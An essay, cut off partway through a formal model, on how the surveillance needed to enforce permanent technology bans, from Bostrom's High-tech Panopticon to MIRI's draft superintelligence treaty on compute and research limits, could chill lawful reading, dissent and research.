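# Chilling effects of the surveillance needed to enforce permanent technology bans

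## The proposal to monitor everyone and the worry about self-censorship

Most legal bans on developing, owning or using a technology can tolerate a few violations, because police and courts stop some offenders and society can absorb the damage the others do. Some writers on catastrophic risk have considered a technology so destructive that a single violation could kill millions of people. A ban on it would have to prevent every violation, and to be sure of that, a government might have to watch everyone, everywhere, for as long as the danger lasted. This surveillance could produce what lawyers call a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful speech, reading, research or association because they fear being watched, misjudged or punished.

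A biology student living under such a ban might think it a mistake but have no wish to break it. She wants to read about what it forbids, write that the danger is exaggerated, and meet others who agree with her, all of which the law allows. But the software that looks for someone preparing an attack also monitors her reading, drafts and meetings. Would she still do these things? And could a government make the monitoring so narrow that she had no reason to hesitate?

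### Easy nukes and the vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explains why a government might need to watch everyone. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put a ball back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The *Vulnerable world hypothesis* reference entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, traces this worry to 1945, when Bertrand Russell asked the House of Lords whether a scientific society must destroy itself.

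Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and an atomic bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what a government could do if anyone could instead set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass.

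The government could ban the research. Universities would close their physics departments and dismiss staff and students, but the government could not explain why without revealing the secret. Some of the excluded students would guess it, an opponent of the ban might publish it to show that the ban was futile, and scientists abroad would discover it independently anyway. The government could then try to restrict the materials, but glass, metal and batteries are everywhere. Order collapses in the pessimistic version of Bostrom's scenario, while in the optimistic version the authorities respond to the loss of a few cities by confiscating glass, executing people on the spot for possessing forbidden items, and watching communities through paid informants, police raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring.

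From this Bostrom generalizes to the vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is roughly the present condition, in which states cannot reliably stop individuals from acting illegally, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

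### Why the threat of punishment is too weak

Criminal law can deter people only if they care what happens to them. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the few who would cause mass destruction even at great harm to themselves, out of ideological hatred, nihilism, revenge, delusion or curiosity. Knowing they would be caught would not stop them, and a trial afterwards would not undo the destruction. He finds it plausible that this group includes more than one person in a million, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

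Bostrom suggests that halving the number of would-be attackers might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows in advance how powerful the technology will be. Killing 15 percent of humanity would take about 1,200 successful attackers if each could kill a million people, but only two if each could kill a billion. Bostrom treats each tenfold range of deaths per attacker as roughly equally likely. Halving the number of attackers doubles the deaths each must cause to reach 15 percent, which is a shift of only 0.3 of a tenfold step. That is 10 percent of a range of three steps and 5 percent of a range of six.

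So he turns to preventive policing, which means stopping the forbidden act before anyone carries it out. To do this, a state must see preparations as they happen. He says whether it can depends on how long the preparations take, how visible they are, and whether observers can tell them apart from behaviour that nobody wants to prohibit. The biology student's position depends on the last condition.

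Bostrom's argument for watching every citizen applies only to technologies that individuals or small groups could use. Where the danger comes from states with strong incentives to do harm, he looks to global governance, and he thinks stronger domestic surveillance could just as easily make matters worse. In a note, he groups a race to build machine superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, with the dangers that arise from strategic incentives. His case for universal surveillance therefore does not automatically extend to a proposed ban on superintelligence, unless small groups become able to build it.

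### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive monitoring could look like. It is named after a prison design in which a guard could observe any inmate. Everybody wears a device around the neck, deliberately given the Orwellian name "freedom tag", with cameras and microphones that point in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and software classifies what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to an officer at a monitoring station, who can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People who persist after repeated warnings may face arrest. People may take the tag off only in places with adequate sensors of their own, which include most indoor spaces and vehicles.

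To protect privacy, software blurs intimate parts of the body, and the system can withhold faces and name tags until an investigation needs them. Software and human overseers also watch the officers for abuse. In a variant, the software sends an anonymized clip to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities receive the identified version only if at least ten of them think it warrants a closer look. These protections limit who sees the recordings and when, but they do little to reduce what the tag records. Bostrom points out that the authorities would not need to break encryption, since they could see whatever people typed and what appeared on their screens.

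Bostrom also argues that the system may soon be affordable. If the cost fell to around US$140 per person per year, he writes, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 percent of world GDP. For 2019, this was true only if GDP is measured at purchasing power parity, which corrects for differences in price levels between countries. Monitoring that year's population of about 7.7 billion would have cost some US$1.08 trillion. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts world output for 2019 at US$140.6 trillion at purchasing power parity and US$88.5 trillion at market exchange rates, so the cost would have been about 0.8 percent of the first figure and 1.2 percent of the second. The World Bank's *The size of the world economy in 2019* gives a lower parity figure, US$133 trillion, but the share is still below 1 percent. Because of growth and inflation since then, the claim now also holds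 at market rates. At US$140 each, monitoring some 8.3 billion people in 2026 would cost roughly 0.9 percent of the US$126.3 trillion in output that the IMF projects.

Bostrom adds that at this price the system would plausibly save money overall, because it could nearly eliminate many forms of ordinary crime and so reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. That saving depends on the state using the tag against theft and assault as well as mass destruction, which is a far wider use than enforcing the ban.

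### What Bostrom claims, and what he leaves open

Bostrom argues only that the hypothesis gives a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance and preventive policing, meaning a reason that counts in favour but that other reasons may outweigh. He says the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He does not go as far as recommending these measures, since he gives no overall verdict on whether the protection from catastrophe would be worth the lost freedom. He also says he will hardly discuss the potential downsides because they are already well known.

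He does list some of them. Better tools of social control could protect despots from rebellion. An intolerant majority could impose itself on every part of life, and people with unpopular beliefs could lose the protection of anonymity. People who think that everything they do is on the record might become "more guarded and blandly conventional", he writes, and avoid saying anything that could attract an outrage mob or leave a permanent mark against them. In the Citizen Lab's *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship* (2026), the legal scholar Jon Penney raises a similar fear about existing data collection, describing the profound chill that comes from a digital profile that follows a person forever.

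Bostrom also limits the purpose of the monitoring to suppressing acts that a very large supermajority strongly disapproves of, and elsewhere he puts that supermajority at more than 99 percent of the population. This would cover destroying a city but not writing an essay against the ban. The restriction is sensible, but the equipment doesn't enforce it. A tag that can recognize bomb-making can presumably also recognize a political meeting, and the people who run it decide which to look for.

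Frightened publics may not keep to the restriction either. Bostrom expects that after a few great cities had been destroyed, voters would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. People with unusual reading habits would then have good reason to change what they read, since they could be jailed despite being innocent.

The paper also describes milder options. Governments could track key materials and equipment, monitor scientists inside certain laboratories, check the backgrounds of staff, and require biotechnology suppliers to know their customers. A small number of closely watched companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed to own a synthesis machine. Even the tag could be limited to a list of "individuals of heightened concern". Bostrom recommends beginning with partial measures, but he warns that they cover only some scenarios and that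 their protection might be temporary.

He still considers the Panopticon an option because a worldwide monitoring system takes years to build, while a blogger might turn a published laboratory result into a usable recipe for mass destruction within days. He therefore considers building the capacity early and leaving it mostly unused, with safeguards such as structured transparency, in which each party learns only what an agreed purpose requires. He concedes that even an idle system may make oppression more likely.

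In a 2018 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson responded to an early version of Bostrom's paper. He argued that a futurist who goes looking for new advantages of stronger governance should look equally hard for new disadvantages. He also said that many people in technology believed small groups were becoming able to do ever more damage, but that he had seen no data series showing this. This second objection is stronger against the popular version of the worry than against Bostrom's, which requires only one future discovery and no past trend. The first objection is harder to answer, because a government can learn little from an advantage of stronger governance until somebody has estimated the disadvantages, and self-censorship is a large part of those.

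### What a chilling effect is

The term "chilling effect" comes from American free-speech law. Penney (2022), in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, traces the conventional account to the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who argued in 1978 that fear of legal punishment deters people from lawful speech and other lawful acts. Later writers added fear of harm to one's privacy. The feared consequence need not come from the state. Calvert (2025), in *Fear of Speaking Out Online*, lists job loss, ostracism and violence alongside legal sanctions. Self-censorship is a narrower idea and means choosing to express less than one wants to in order to avoid punishment or disapproval. Penney finds the conventional account incomplete because people under observation don't only fall silent but also start to say and do what they think others expect, which is close to what Bostrom calls "blandly conventional".

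A ban is meant to deter people from breaking it, so if the tag frightens a would-be bomber into giving up, that should not be counted as a harm. Youn (2013) describes a chilling effect as an indirect result of government action. Under a technology ban, the indirect result is the effect on people who were never going to break it. But governments can also chill lawful behavior on purpose. The introduction to Penney's later book, *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, describes officials who use surveillance and threats of prosecution to discourage lawful protest. Whether the act people give up was lawful is therefore a safer test of a chilling effect than whether the government intended to discourage it.

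Three kinds of lawful activity are most exposed to self-censorship. The first is dissent, including dissent about the ban itself. Critics of a secret or dangerous technology often have to handle the very information that the authorities want to contain. Bostrom cites the American magazine *The Progressive*, which published secrets about the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, argued that secrecy protected the weapons programme by letting a few designated experts put subjects beyond public debate. Even if he was reckless, an inspector would have trouble separating his political argument from the technical information he used to make it.

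Unorthodox research is vulnerable to chilling effects for a similar reason. Bostrom is openly suspicious of amateur biology and asks whether glow-in-the-dark house plants are worth the spread of such skills. A legislature might agree and forbid some of it. The chilling effect would begin when a researcher dropped a permitted project because its supplies or search terms resembled those of a forbidden one.

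The remaining case is new social movements, which usually start with a handful of people whose views most others dislike and who need somewhere to meet before they can defend themselves in public. Bostrom applies his 99 percent test to acts such as mass murder, and his argument does not extend it to opinions. But a young movement may well have the support of fewer than one person in a hundred, so if officials ever applied the test to causes, it would not protect such a movement.

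### Permanent and indefinite bans

How much the monitoring and self-censorship matter depends partly on how long they last. Neither a permanent ban nor an indefinite one has an end date, but an indefinite ban is meant to end once stated conditions hold, for example once a reliable defence exists. Bostrom does not discuss bans in these terms, but his account of vulnerabilities shows when each would fit. A vulnerability opens when someone discovers the dangerous technique. It closes when protective technology makes the damage tolerable at reasonable cost, or when civilization loses the ability to use the technique. If no protection is possible and that ability remains, the world stays vulnerable permanently. Bostrom thinks nuclear weapons may be an example.

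A government that imposes a ban will often not know which situation it is in. It may promise to lift the monitoring when a defence arrives, but that may never happen. The biology student could expect to wear the tag for the rest of her life under a permanent ban. An indefinite ban would at least let her argue that the conditions for ending it had been met, although she would still be wearing the tag when she did.

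## What inspectors would have to watch to enforce a ban

Bostrom designed the freedom tag for the worst case, in which anyone could cause mass destruction with household materials. Most dangerous technologies are harder to use than that, so inspectors could enforce a ban without watching the whole population. They could watch the materials the technology needs, the machines that make or run it, the people who know how to build it, or the ideas behind it.

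### Materials, machines, people and ideas

Nuclear inspectors can do much of their job by watching materials. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium are hard to produce, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) watches the places that handle them. The agency monitors over 700 declared facilities and has 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 23,000 seals, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft AI treaty that borrows heavily from nuclear inspections. An inspector who checks the seal on a container of uranium learns nothing about what the plant's physicists read or whom they meet. Enriched uranium is a chokepoint, meaning a scarce material, machine or supplier that a dangerous activity requires and that inspectors can watch instead of people.

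When the materials are too common to track, inspectors may be able to monitor a scarce machine instead. Bostrom suggests, for this reason, that a few monitored companies should make DNA to order. The companies would see which sequences the biology student bought, but not her drafts or meetings.

Another option is to watch the people who can use a dangerous technique. Bostrom thinks some of these techniques might be difficult at first, so that for several years only trained staff in one type of laboratory could use them. Stricter screening of job applicants would then reduce the risk. But this would only help until the technique became easy enough to spread, because the people who could misuse it would no longer all belong to one profession.

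The last option is to watch ideas. Bostrom calls censorship a stopgap at best, since somebody else can rediscover a dangerous idea even if nobody leaks it. Watching ideas is also the option most likely to discourage lawful inquiry, because inspectors can find an idea only by looking at what people read, write, teach and say.

The kind of surveillance needed depends on what Bostrom asks about the preparations, namely how long they take, how visible they are, and whether they look innocent. Enriching uranium for a bomb takes a long time and a large plant. Civil reactors use enriched uranium too, so the plant alone is weak evidence of a weapons program, but inspectors can measure how enriched the material is. At the other extreme, Bostrom imagines a thermonuclear weapon that anyone could make at the kitchen sink in an afternoon. Monthly inspections and satellites would be useless against it.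 Only someone watching the kitchen at the time could intervene, and even they might think the person was repairing an appliance until it was nearly too late.

Some dangers can be controlled without monitoring individuals in advance. In Bostrom's example of a much worse form of global warming, emissions take time to build up, so a government can punish polluters afterwards and tolerate a few going unpunished.

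### A draft treaty that begins with computer chips

Scher and his colleagues try to keep a ban on superintelligence close to the nuclear model. They belong to the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Their draft, published in November 2025, is the most detailed current proposal, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other states could join, and a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections.

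MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 concedes that software is much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. The draft therefore concentrates on hardware, whose supply depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and only ASML builds the lithography machines needed to make them.

Developers train an AI model by having computers repeatedly adjust its internal numbers. The draft prohibits training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP). Before a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the Technical Body must receive the training code and supervised access to the data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing. The developers may use only techniques on an approved list. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission.

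The upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is low by recent standards. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. People could keep using these models, since anyone can already download many of them, but nobody could retrain one with more than 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because no one can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Their July 2026 conference version keeps the limits of 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

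To stop people from training large models in secret, the draft also restricts hardware. It measures chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 AI chip. Anyone with more than 16 would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about US$500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. At a realistic speed, an unmonitored owner of 16 H100s could reach the draft's lower limit of 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days but would need two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴.

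The treaty provisions described so far would hardly affect people who only use AI or argue about it. Owners could keep their chips and run existing models on them, and inspectors would mostly look at data centres, code and the flow of data between chips. Training data is an exception because it may include personal or medical information. Inspectors could examine it, but their access would be logged and rules would forbid copying.

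The draft also does not require inspectors to monitor what people ask existing models to do. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence. If developers trained a model that was capable enough before a treaty took effect, inspectors would have to control its use as well as its training, which would be more invasive, according to the draft's commentary. Governments would need to reassess capability for each new generation of models.

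### Small clusters are hard to find

Satellites can spot a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips, because each draws about as much power as an average American home. Intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. Scher and colleagues are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

The draft rates eleven methods of finding chips within a country. Satellite images and site inspections work well for the largest clusters. For a cluster of 16 chips, satellites and electricity monitoring don't help. Domestic authorities would depend mainly on mandatory reports, payments to owners who hand over their chips, monitoring of the black market, and sting operations in which officers pose as buyers or sellers. Interviews and whistleblowers would help somewhat. Even so, the authorities would need until the second year to register every cluster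 of this size. None of the eleven methods would find a lone H100 chip, and under the draft's timetable authorities would never register one.

Satellites cannot detect a small cluster of chips, so inspectors looking for one have to monitor people as well as machines. They have to examine what people buy and whom they trade with, and gather reports from their colleagues.

The draft reduces this by leaving most small owners alone. Governments would make reasonable efforts to notice when somebody combined loose chips into a larger cluster, but would not have to register every chip. Scher and colleagues nevertheless say the Technical Body might have to lower the limit from 16 to 8.

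### Restrictions on research and researchers

Limits on chips alone would not be enough, because better algorithms let developers build an equally capable model with less computation. Article VIII therefore restricts research that would bring superintelligence materially closer or make violations harder to detect. The restrictions cover major improvements in general training methods, techniques for training outside monitored facilities, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, remains unrestricted. A Research Controls division would sort the restricted work into controlled research, which governments must monitor, and banned research, which they must prevent.

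States must not "assist, encourage, or share" banned research, which the article expressly says includes teaching and publishing. The wording binds governments, but the commentary makes each state responsible for preventing these activities within its borders, so a professor could not teach a banned training method and a journal could not print it. The article does not forbid saying that the treaty is a mistake, but a computer scientist who thinks the division has banned a harmless method may be unable to show that it is harmless without describing it.

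Howard Morland had the same problem with the hydrogen bomb, and the draft cites the "born secret" doctrine behind his case as a precedent. The doctrine comes from the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and restricts information about making atomic weapons from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out. Scher and colleagues note that its constitutionality remains unresolved because the government dropped the *Progressive* case before the Supreme Court could rule.

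What counts as restricted research can also change. The division can redefine the categories, and the Technical Body's director-general can change them immediately if delay would pose a security risk. Such an immediate change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council, which governs the coalition, approves it. The restrictions could be extended to other kinds of AI, such as brain-inspired systems, if these seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. A student choosing a doctoral topic could ask the division whether it was lawful now, but would have to guess whether it would still be lawful in four years.

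Article IX sets out how inspectors might check that researchers comply. Each state would have an agency that stays in touch with people working near the restricted areas and penalizes violations. The commentary says the penalties may need to be severe, and a note suggests exploring whether deliberately trying to build superintelligence could count as a crime against humanity. Inspectors could use three further methods:

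- American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who used to work on restricted topics or who now work in adjacent areas, with the researcher's own government overseeing the interview if it wished.
- The division could monitor where these researchers are employed.
- The two countries could place auditors inside high-risk organizations, including former AI research organizations and those with projects that are hard to distinguish from restricted research.

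Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They counted 2,708 contributors to six well-known AI models and raised the total to about 5,000 to allow for other companies. Only hundreds may be critical to the most advanced work. But wider definitions would include the 70,000 or so people who attend the top AI conferences, the roughly one million who work for the relevant hardware companies, or the millions or tens of millions who have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

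Even 70,000 people would be only about one in 120,000 of the world's population, so monitoring them would be far narrower than the High-tech Panopticon. Yet these are the people best able to say whether the ban is technically sound. Many of them would be monitored because their lawful work resembles forbidden work, and Bostrom's third question is hardest to answer in these cases. Aaron Scher acknowledges in a talk on the proposal, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, that inspectors would struggle to distinguish benign AI activities from dangerous ones.

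The commentary on Article VIII also relies on researchers' wish to be "law-abiding, gainfully employed citizens", and predicts that steps to put dangerous research outside accepted social norms will have a large effect. That is plausible, but a norm is less precise than a legal definition. A head of department who has learned that a field is disreputable may turn down a permitted project in a related area without checking what the division banned.

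The draft acknowledges that a group working on a different approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. Partly for this reason, it protects whistleblowers and offers them asylum. These protections would make it safer to report a real violation, but they would also make researchers more aware that a colleague could misunderstand their work and report it in good faith.

### How long the ban would last, and who might misuse it

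Article XV gives the agreement "unlimited duration", like that of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but Scher and colleagues intend the ban to last only until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They think this could take decades. Their suggested conditions for lifting the ban include a research field with a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), an established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse.

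These conditions appear in their explanation, not in the treaty's articles, and they leave the details open. The Executive Council would hold a review conference every three years, but every member would have to consent to an amendment. The initial members would be the United States and China, so either could keep the restrictions in place after the other thought the danger had passed. A state could withdraw with 12 months' notice but would have to give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable.

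Scher and colleagues consider whether their plan would enable authoritarianism. They accept that governments could misuse some of it, including the tracking of researchers, but argue that the present course is far more dangerous. They expect that without a treaty, a private company will build superintelligence with minimal public oversight, perhaps under the control of one to ten people, who could gain unrivalled economic and military power if it obeyed them. They add that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts the publication of nuclear research. To reduce abuse, they propose narrow legal authority, shared control among states, and transparency.

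This answer depends heavily on the forecast that a company will build superintelligence soon. Someone who doubts that forecast has much less reason to accept the tracking of researchers as the smaller danger. The answer also concerns who might seize power, but researchers may censor themselves even if nobody does. A researcher could avoid a lawful topic under scrupulously honest inspectors because she couldn't predict what they would treat as a violation next year.

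### Why monitoring tends to widen

The draft's limits would have to be lowered over time to stay equally strict, because the computation needed for a dangerous model has been falling. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the limit on unmonitored chips would have to drop from 16 H100s to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years. It would fall below one chip after about two and a half years.

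After that, the limit would approach the capacity of home computers. MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer hardware, so if the limit fell threefold each year, it would reach an ordinary home computer in roughly three and a half to four and a half years.

The real rate may be much higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post MIRI published in December 2025, suggests that the computation needed to match an existing capability might fall by a factor of 60 each year. This is the relevant rate for a fixed safety limit. The table applies the same calculation to both rates and to a much slower one, to show what might happen if a research ban stopped most progress but not all.

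| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Limit falls from 16 H100s to one after | Limit reaches a home computer after |
|---|---|---|
| 60-fold | 8 months | 11 to 15 months |
| 3-fold | 2.5 years | 3.5 to 4.6 years |
| 1.2-fold (illustration) | 15 years | 21 to 28 years |

These figures show how fast the limit would have to fall to stay equally strict, but not when a home computer would become dangerous, because the draft's limits include a safety margin of unknown size. Scher and colleagues say that models trained with around 10²² FLOP have so far appeared harmless, but a margin only delays the problem. If dangerous training needed 10²⁶ FLOP today and that requirement fell threefold a year, it would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about four years. If it fell 60-fold a year, that would take little more than one year. Sixteen unmonitored H100s could then complete the training in two years.

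The 60-fold estimate may also overstate what would happen under a treaty. Developers probably catch up faster when they can learn from leaders who keep releasing better models, and the treaty is meant to stop those releases. The slow rate in the last row could therefore be realistic. Even at that rate, the limit would fall to a single chip in about fifteen years, while Scher and colleagues say a halt might have to last for decades. They expect that some progress may be impossible to prevent, and they want the Technical Body to test new models regularly so it can adjust the limits.

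Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, according to the same 2024 estimate. Another invention with the same effect, which might come with little warning, would require lowering the limit from 16 H100s to about two to keep it equally strict. Since publishing the draft, MIRI has examined other threats to the limits. In an April 2026 post, it considered whether developers could undermine a treaty through covert training spread over many sites. In an August post, it examined inference scaling, in which a model performs better by using more computation while answering. A limit on training alone does not restrict that extra computation.

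The same pressure exists outside AI. Bostrom says it would be sensible to discourage research into laser isotope separation, a method of enriching uranium. Any technique that makes weapons-grade material with less energy or in a smaller plant would make nuclear weapons easier to build and leave inspectors with less to see. A government that wants to keep watching only large plants therefore has a reason to restrict research that would make small plants possible.

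Scher and colleagues argue for restricting AI research because, if algorithms keep improving, monitoring data centres will stop being enough and consumer computers will become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they say that it is "certainly not morally desirable to do so". They hope that restricting research will avoid a choice between monitoring those computers and accepting the danger. If the restrictions failed, individuals or small groups might be able to build superintelligence with equipment they already owned, and Bostrom's argument for watching everyone would then apply to AI as well.

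Enforcing Article VIII's research restrictions would let governments monitor tens of thousands of researchers instead of billions of people's computers. But enforcers would need to know what those researchers are working on, teaching and preparing to publish, whereas a chip inspector needs to know only what a machine is computing. If a banned algorithm leaked despite the restrictions, governments would have to consider monitoring home computers too, and they would still have reason to watch researchers in case they found a better algorithm.

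## How being watched leads people to hold back

Monitoring can discourage lawful activity even among people who have no wish to break a ban, but legal scholars disagree about why. Some think people fear that an official or a court will mistake a lawful act for a crime. Others think being watched makes people cautious even when punishment is unlikely, or leads them to behave as they think others expect. If people mainly fear mistakes, a narrow law and careful inspectors might be enough to reassure them, but if they are reacting to the observation itself, the government would have to observe less.

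To compare the explanations, suppose a government permanently bans making any of twelve listed viruses and permits everything else. The biology student wants to read about how these viruses spread, write an essay arguing that the list is too long, and perhaps research a related virus that is not on it.

### Fear of a mistaken accusation

The standard legal explanation, from Schauer's *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978), is that people hold back because of legal uncertainty as well as fear of punishment. People may know they are innocent but not trust the courts to agree, as Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) summarizes it.

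The US Supreme Court had already described this reaction in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a case about an Alabama libel law. Justice William Brennan wrote that if critics of officials had to guarantee every factual claim, they might withhold even true ones because they doubted they could prove them in court or feared the expense of trying. Justice Elena Kagan made a similar point in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about violent threats. In a passage quoted in Freedom Forum's *Chilling Effect*, she wrote that a speaker may fear misjudging whether a statement is a threat, the legal system misjudging it, or legal costs whatever the outcome. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Factsheet Chilling Effect* (2025) also lists vague restrictions and disproportionate penalties as causes of chilling effects.

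If Schauer is right, the ban on twelve viruses should have a small chilling effect, mostly on work close to the boundary. The student's essay is safe because it can't be mistaken for a banned virus. Her research on the unlisted relative is riskier because an inspector might confuse the two viruses, and the laboratory could lose a year's work while it proved the error. A precise list therefore addresses only the first of Kagan's fears. To address the other two, the government would also need accurate tests and a quick, cheap way to clear people.

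Courts can give innocent speakers less to fear by requiring prosecutors to prove what a speaker intended, though some harmful speakers then go free. A government enforcing a ban on technology that could cause mass destruction would find it hard to risk letting offenders go free in this way, since an inspector who waits for proof of intent may not act until someone has made a dangerous virus.

It is also unclear how large the margin should be. Schauer admitted that his assumptions about behaviour were "most likely unprovable", and the legal scholar Leslie Kendrick later called their empirical basis "weak" and "flimsy". To measure a chilling effect, a researcher has to know what people would have said if they had not been afraid.

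### Observation without punishment

The privacy scholar Daniel Solove extended the explanation to people who do not expect to be prosecuted. He compares surveillance to environmental pollution because it creates a general atmosphere in which people censor themselves. As Penney explains, they may worry that officials will label them as deviants, or that somebody will leak their records or use the records against them years later. One of Solove's examples is Martin Luther King Jr., whom officials tried to discredit and blackmail with information from surveillance.

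The privacy scholar Neil Richards stresses intellectual privacy, the freedom to read and think without being watched. Surveillance can lead people to hold back even when they face no threat of punishment. In *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting*, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2014) studied companies that track people online to choose which advertisements to show them. He argues that people who suspect such tracking may hesitate to look up medical information or read about certain political topics.

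Reading is especially vulnerable to chilling effects because people often read before they have made up their minds. A student who can defend every sentence of her finished essay might still mind very much if a stranger read her search history, which would contain bad guesses, morbid questions and sources she later rejected.

On this view, keeping the list of banned viruses short does little to reduce the chilling effect, which depends on how much inspectors see while enforcing the ban. If they only check orders for DNA, a student can still read and write in private. But if they search everyone's messages for signs of twelve banned viruses, they may discourage reading on any subject, because they have to look through messages on every subject to find the relevant ones. Bostrom's freedom tag, a wearable device that would constantly record video and audio, would have this problem even if it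 enforced a single narrow ban.

American courts have been reluctant to treat observation alone as an injury. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court held that people who said the US Army's collection of data about civilians chilled their speech could not sue over a "subjective" chill without a specific harm or the threat of one. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), it called similar fears about surveillance by the National Security Agency "too speculative". These rulings decided who may sue, so they are weak evidence about whether people change their behaviour, but they suggest that someone the government merely watched might have no remedy in an American court. The European Court of Human Rights was more receptive in *Altuğ Taner Akçam v. Turkey*, where it described opinions on public matters as "of a vulnerable nature" and gave weight to the mere possibility of interference.

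### Following what others seem to expect

Penney's alternative is that people who are unsure how to behave do what they think others expect. They look for the relevant social norm and follow it, sometimes by saying nothing but more often by saying or doing something that fits. Kaminski and Witnov (2015), in *The Conforming Effect*, draw on social psychology to argue that people under surveillance conform to what they think the group expects, even when they are unaware of it.

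Fear of the law can also change what people say without silencing them. In the abstract of a 2025 article posted on LexBlog, the legal scholar Helen Norton writes that speakers who fear punishment often express themselves less or differently. So a change in tone does not by itself show whether people feared the law or social disapproval.

The student could learn from a clear ban what is illegal, but not what respectable people think of someone who studies these viruses. If the government introduced the ban after an attack that killed thousands, she might conclude that decent people support it. She could then write an essay praising the list, or move to plant genetics, without fearing prosecution. The chilling effect could so reach subjects far outside the ban. It would also be hard to notice, because students would publish as many essays as before and only the opinions in them would change.

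Conformity could also encourage people to speak. Penney observes that it leads to more abusive or polarizing speech where such speech is the norm. If laboratory heads and officials openly welcomed criticism of the ban, the student might find it easier to criticize. For research that leads towards superintelligence, however, Scher and colleagues want a discouraging norm, and their draft treaty relies partly on making such work disreputable.

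Penney also predicts that more personal threats have more effect. If so, a published list of viruses would deter the student less than an officer asking her through her freedom tag why she is reading about one of them. Levy, in *Chilling Effects and Unequal Subjects*, finds Penney's account persuasive and uses it to ask how chilling effects differ between people. For example, a tenured professor and a foreign student on a temporary visa could face very different risks from testing the same law.

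More than one of these explanations can be true. Penney expects Schauer's and Solove's each to account for some cases, and both are consistent with the drop he measured in visits to sensitive Wikipedia articles after the 2013 surveillance revelations. But the explanations imply different precautions: clear rules and few mistakes on Schauer's account, less observation on the privacy scholars', and a public culture in which opposing the ban is normal on Penney's.

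### A model of one person's choice

Fear of punishment is the easiest of these motives to put into mathematics. Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025), in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, model a person who wants to express some amount of dissent and an authority that may punish her for it. The model uses five quantities:

- Desired dissent, δ, is how much she would express if she had nothing to fear, from 0 (none) to 1 (the maximum).
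- Boldness, β, is how much she values acting as she wishes compared with avoiding punishment.
- Tolerance, τ, is the highest level of dissent that the authority leaves unpunished.
- Severity, ψ, is the size of the punishment.
- Surveillance, ν, is the probability that the authority notices even the quietest act.

She chooses a level of dissent, a, between 0 and δ. The authority notices her with probability ν + (1 − ν)a, so it is more likely to notice louder dissent. If ν is 0.2, for instance, it notices dissent of 0.5 with probability 0.6. It punishes her only if it notices her dissent and a exceeds τ. Her payoff is β(1 − δ + a) minus any punishment, so she loses β for each unit of dissent she holds back.

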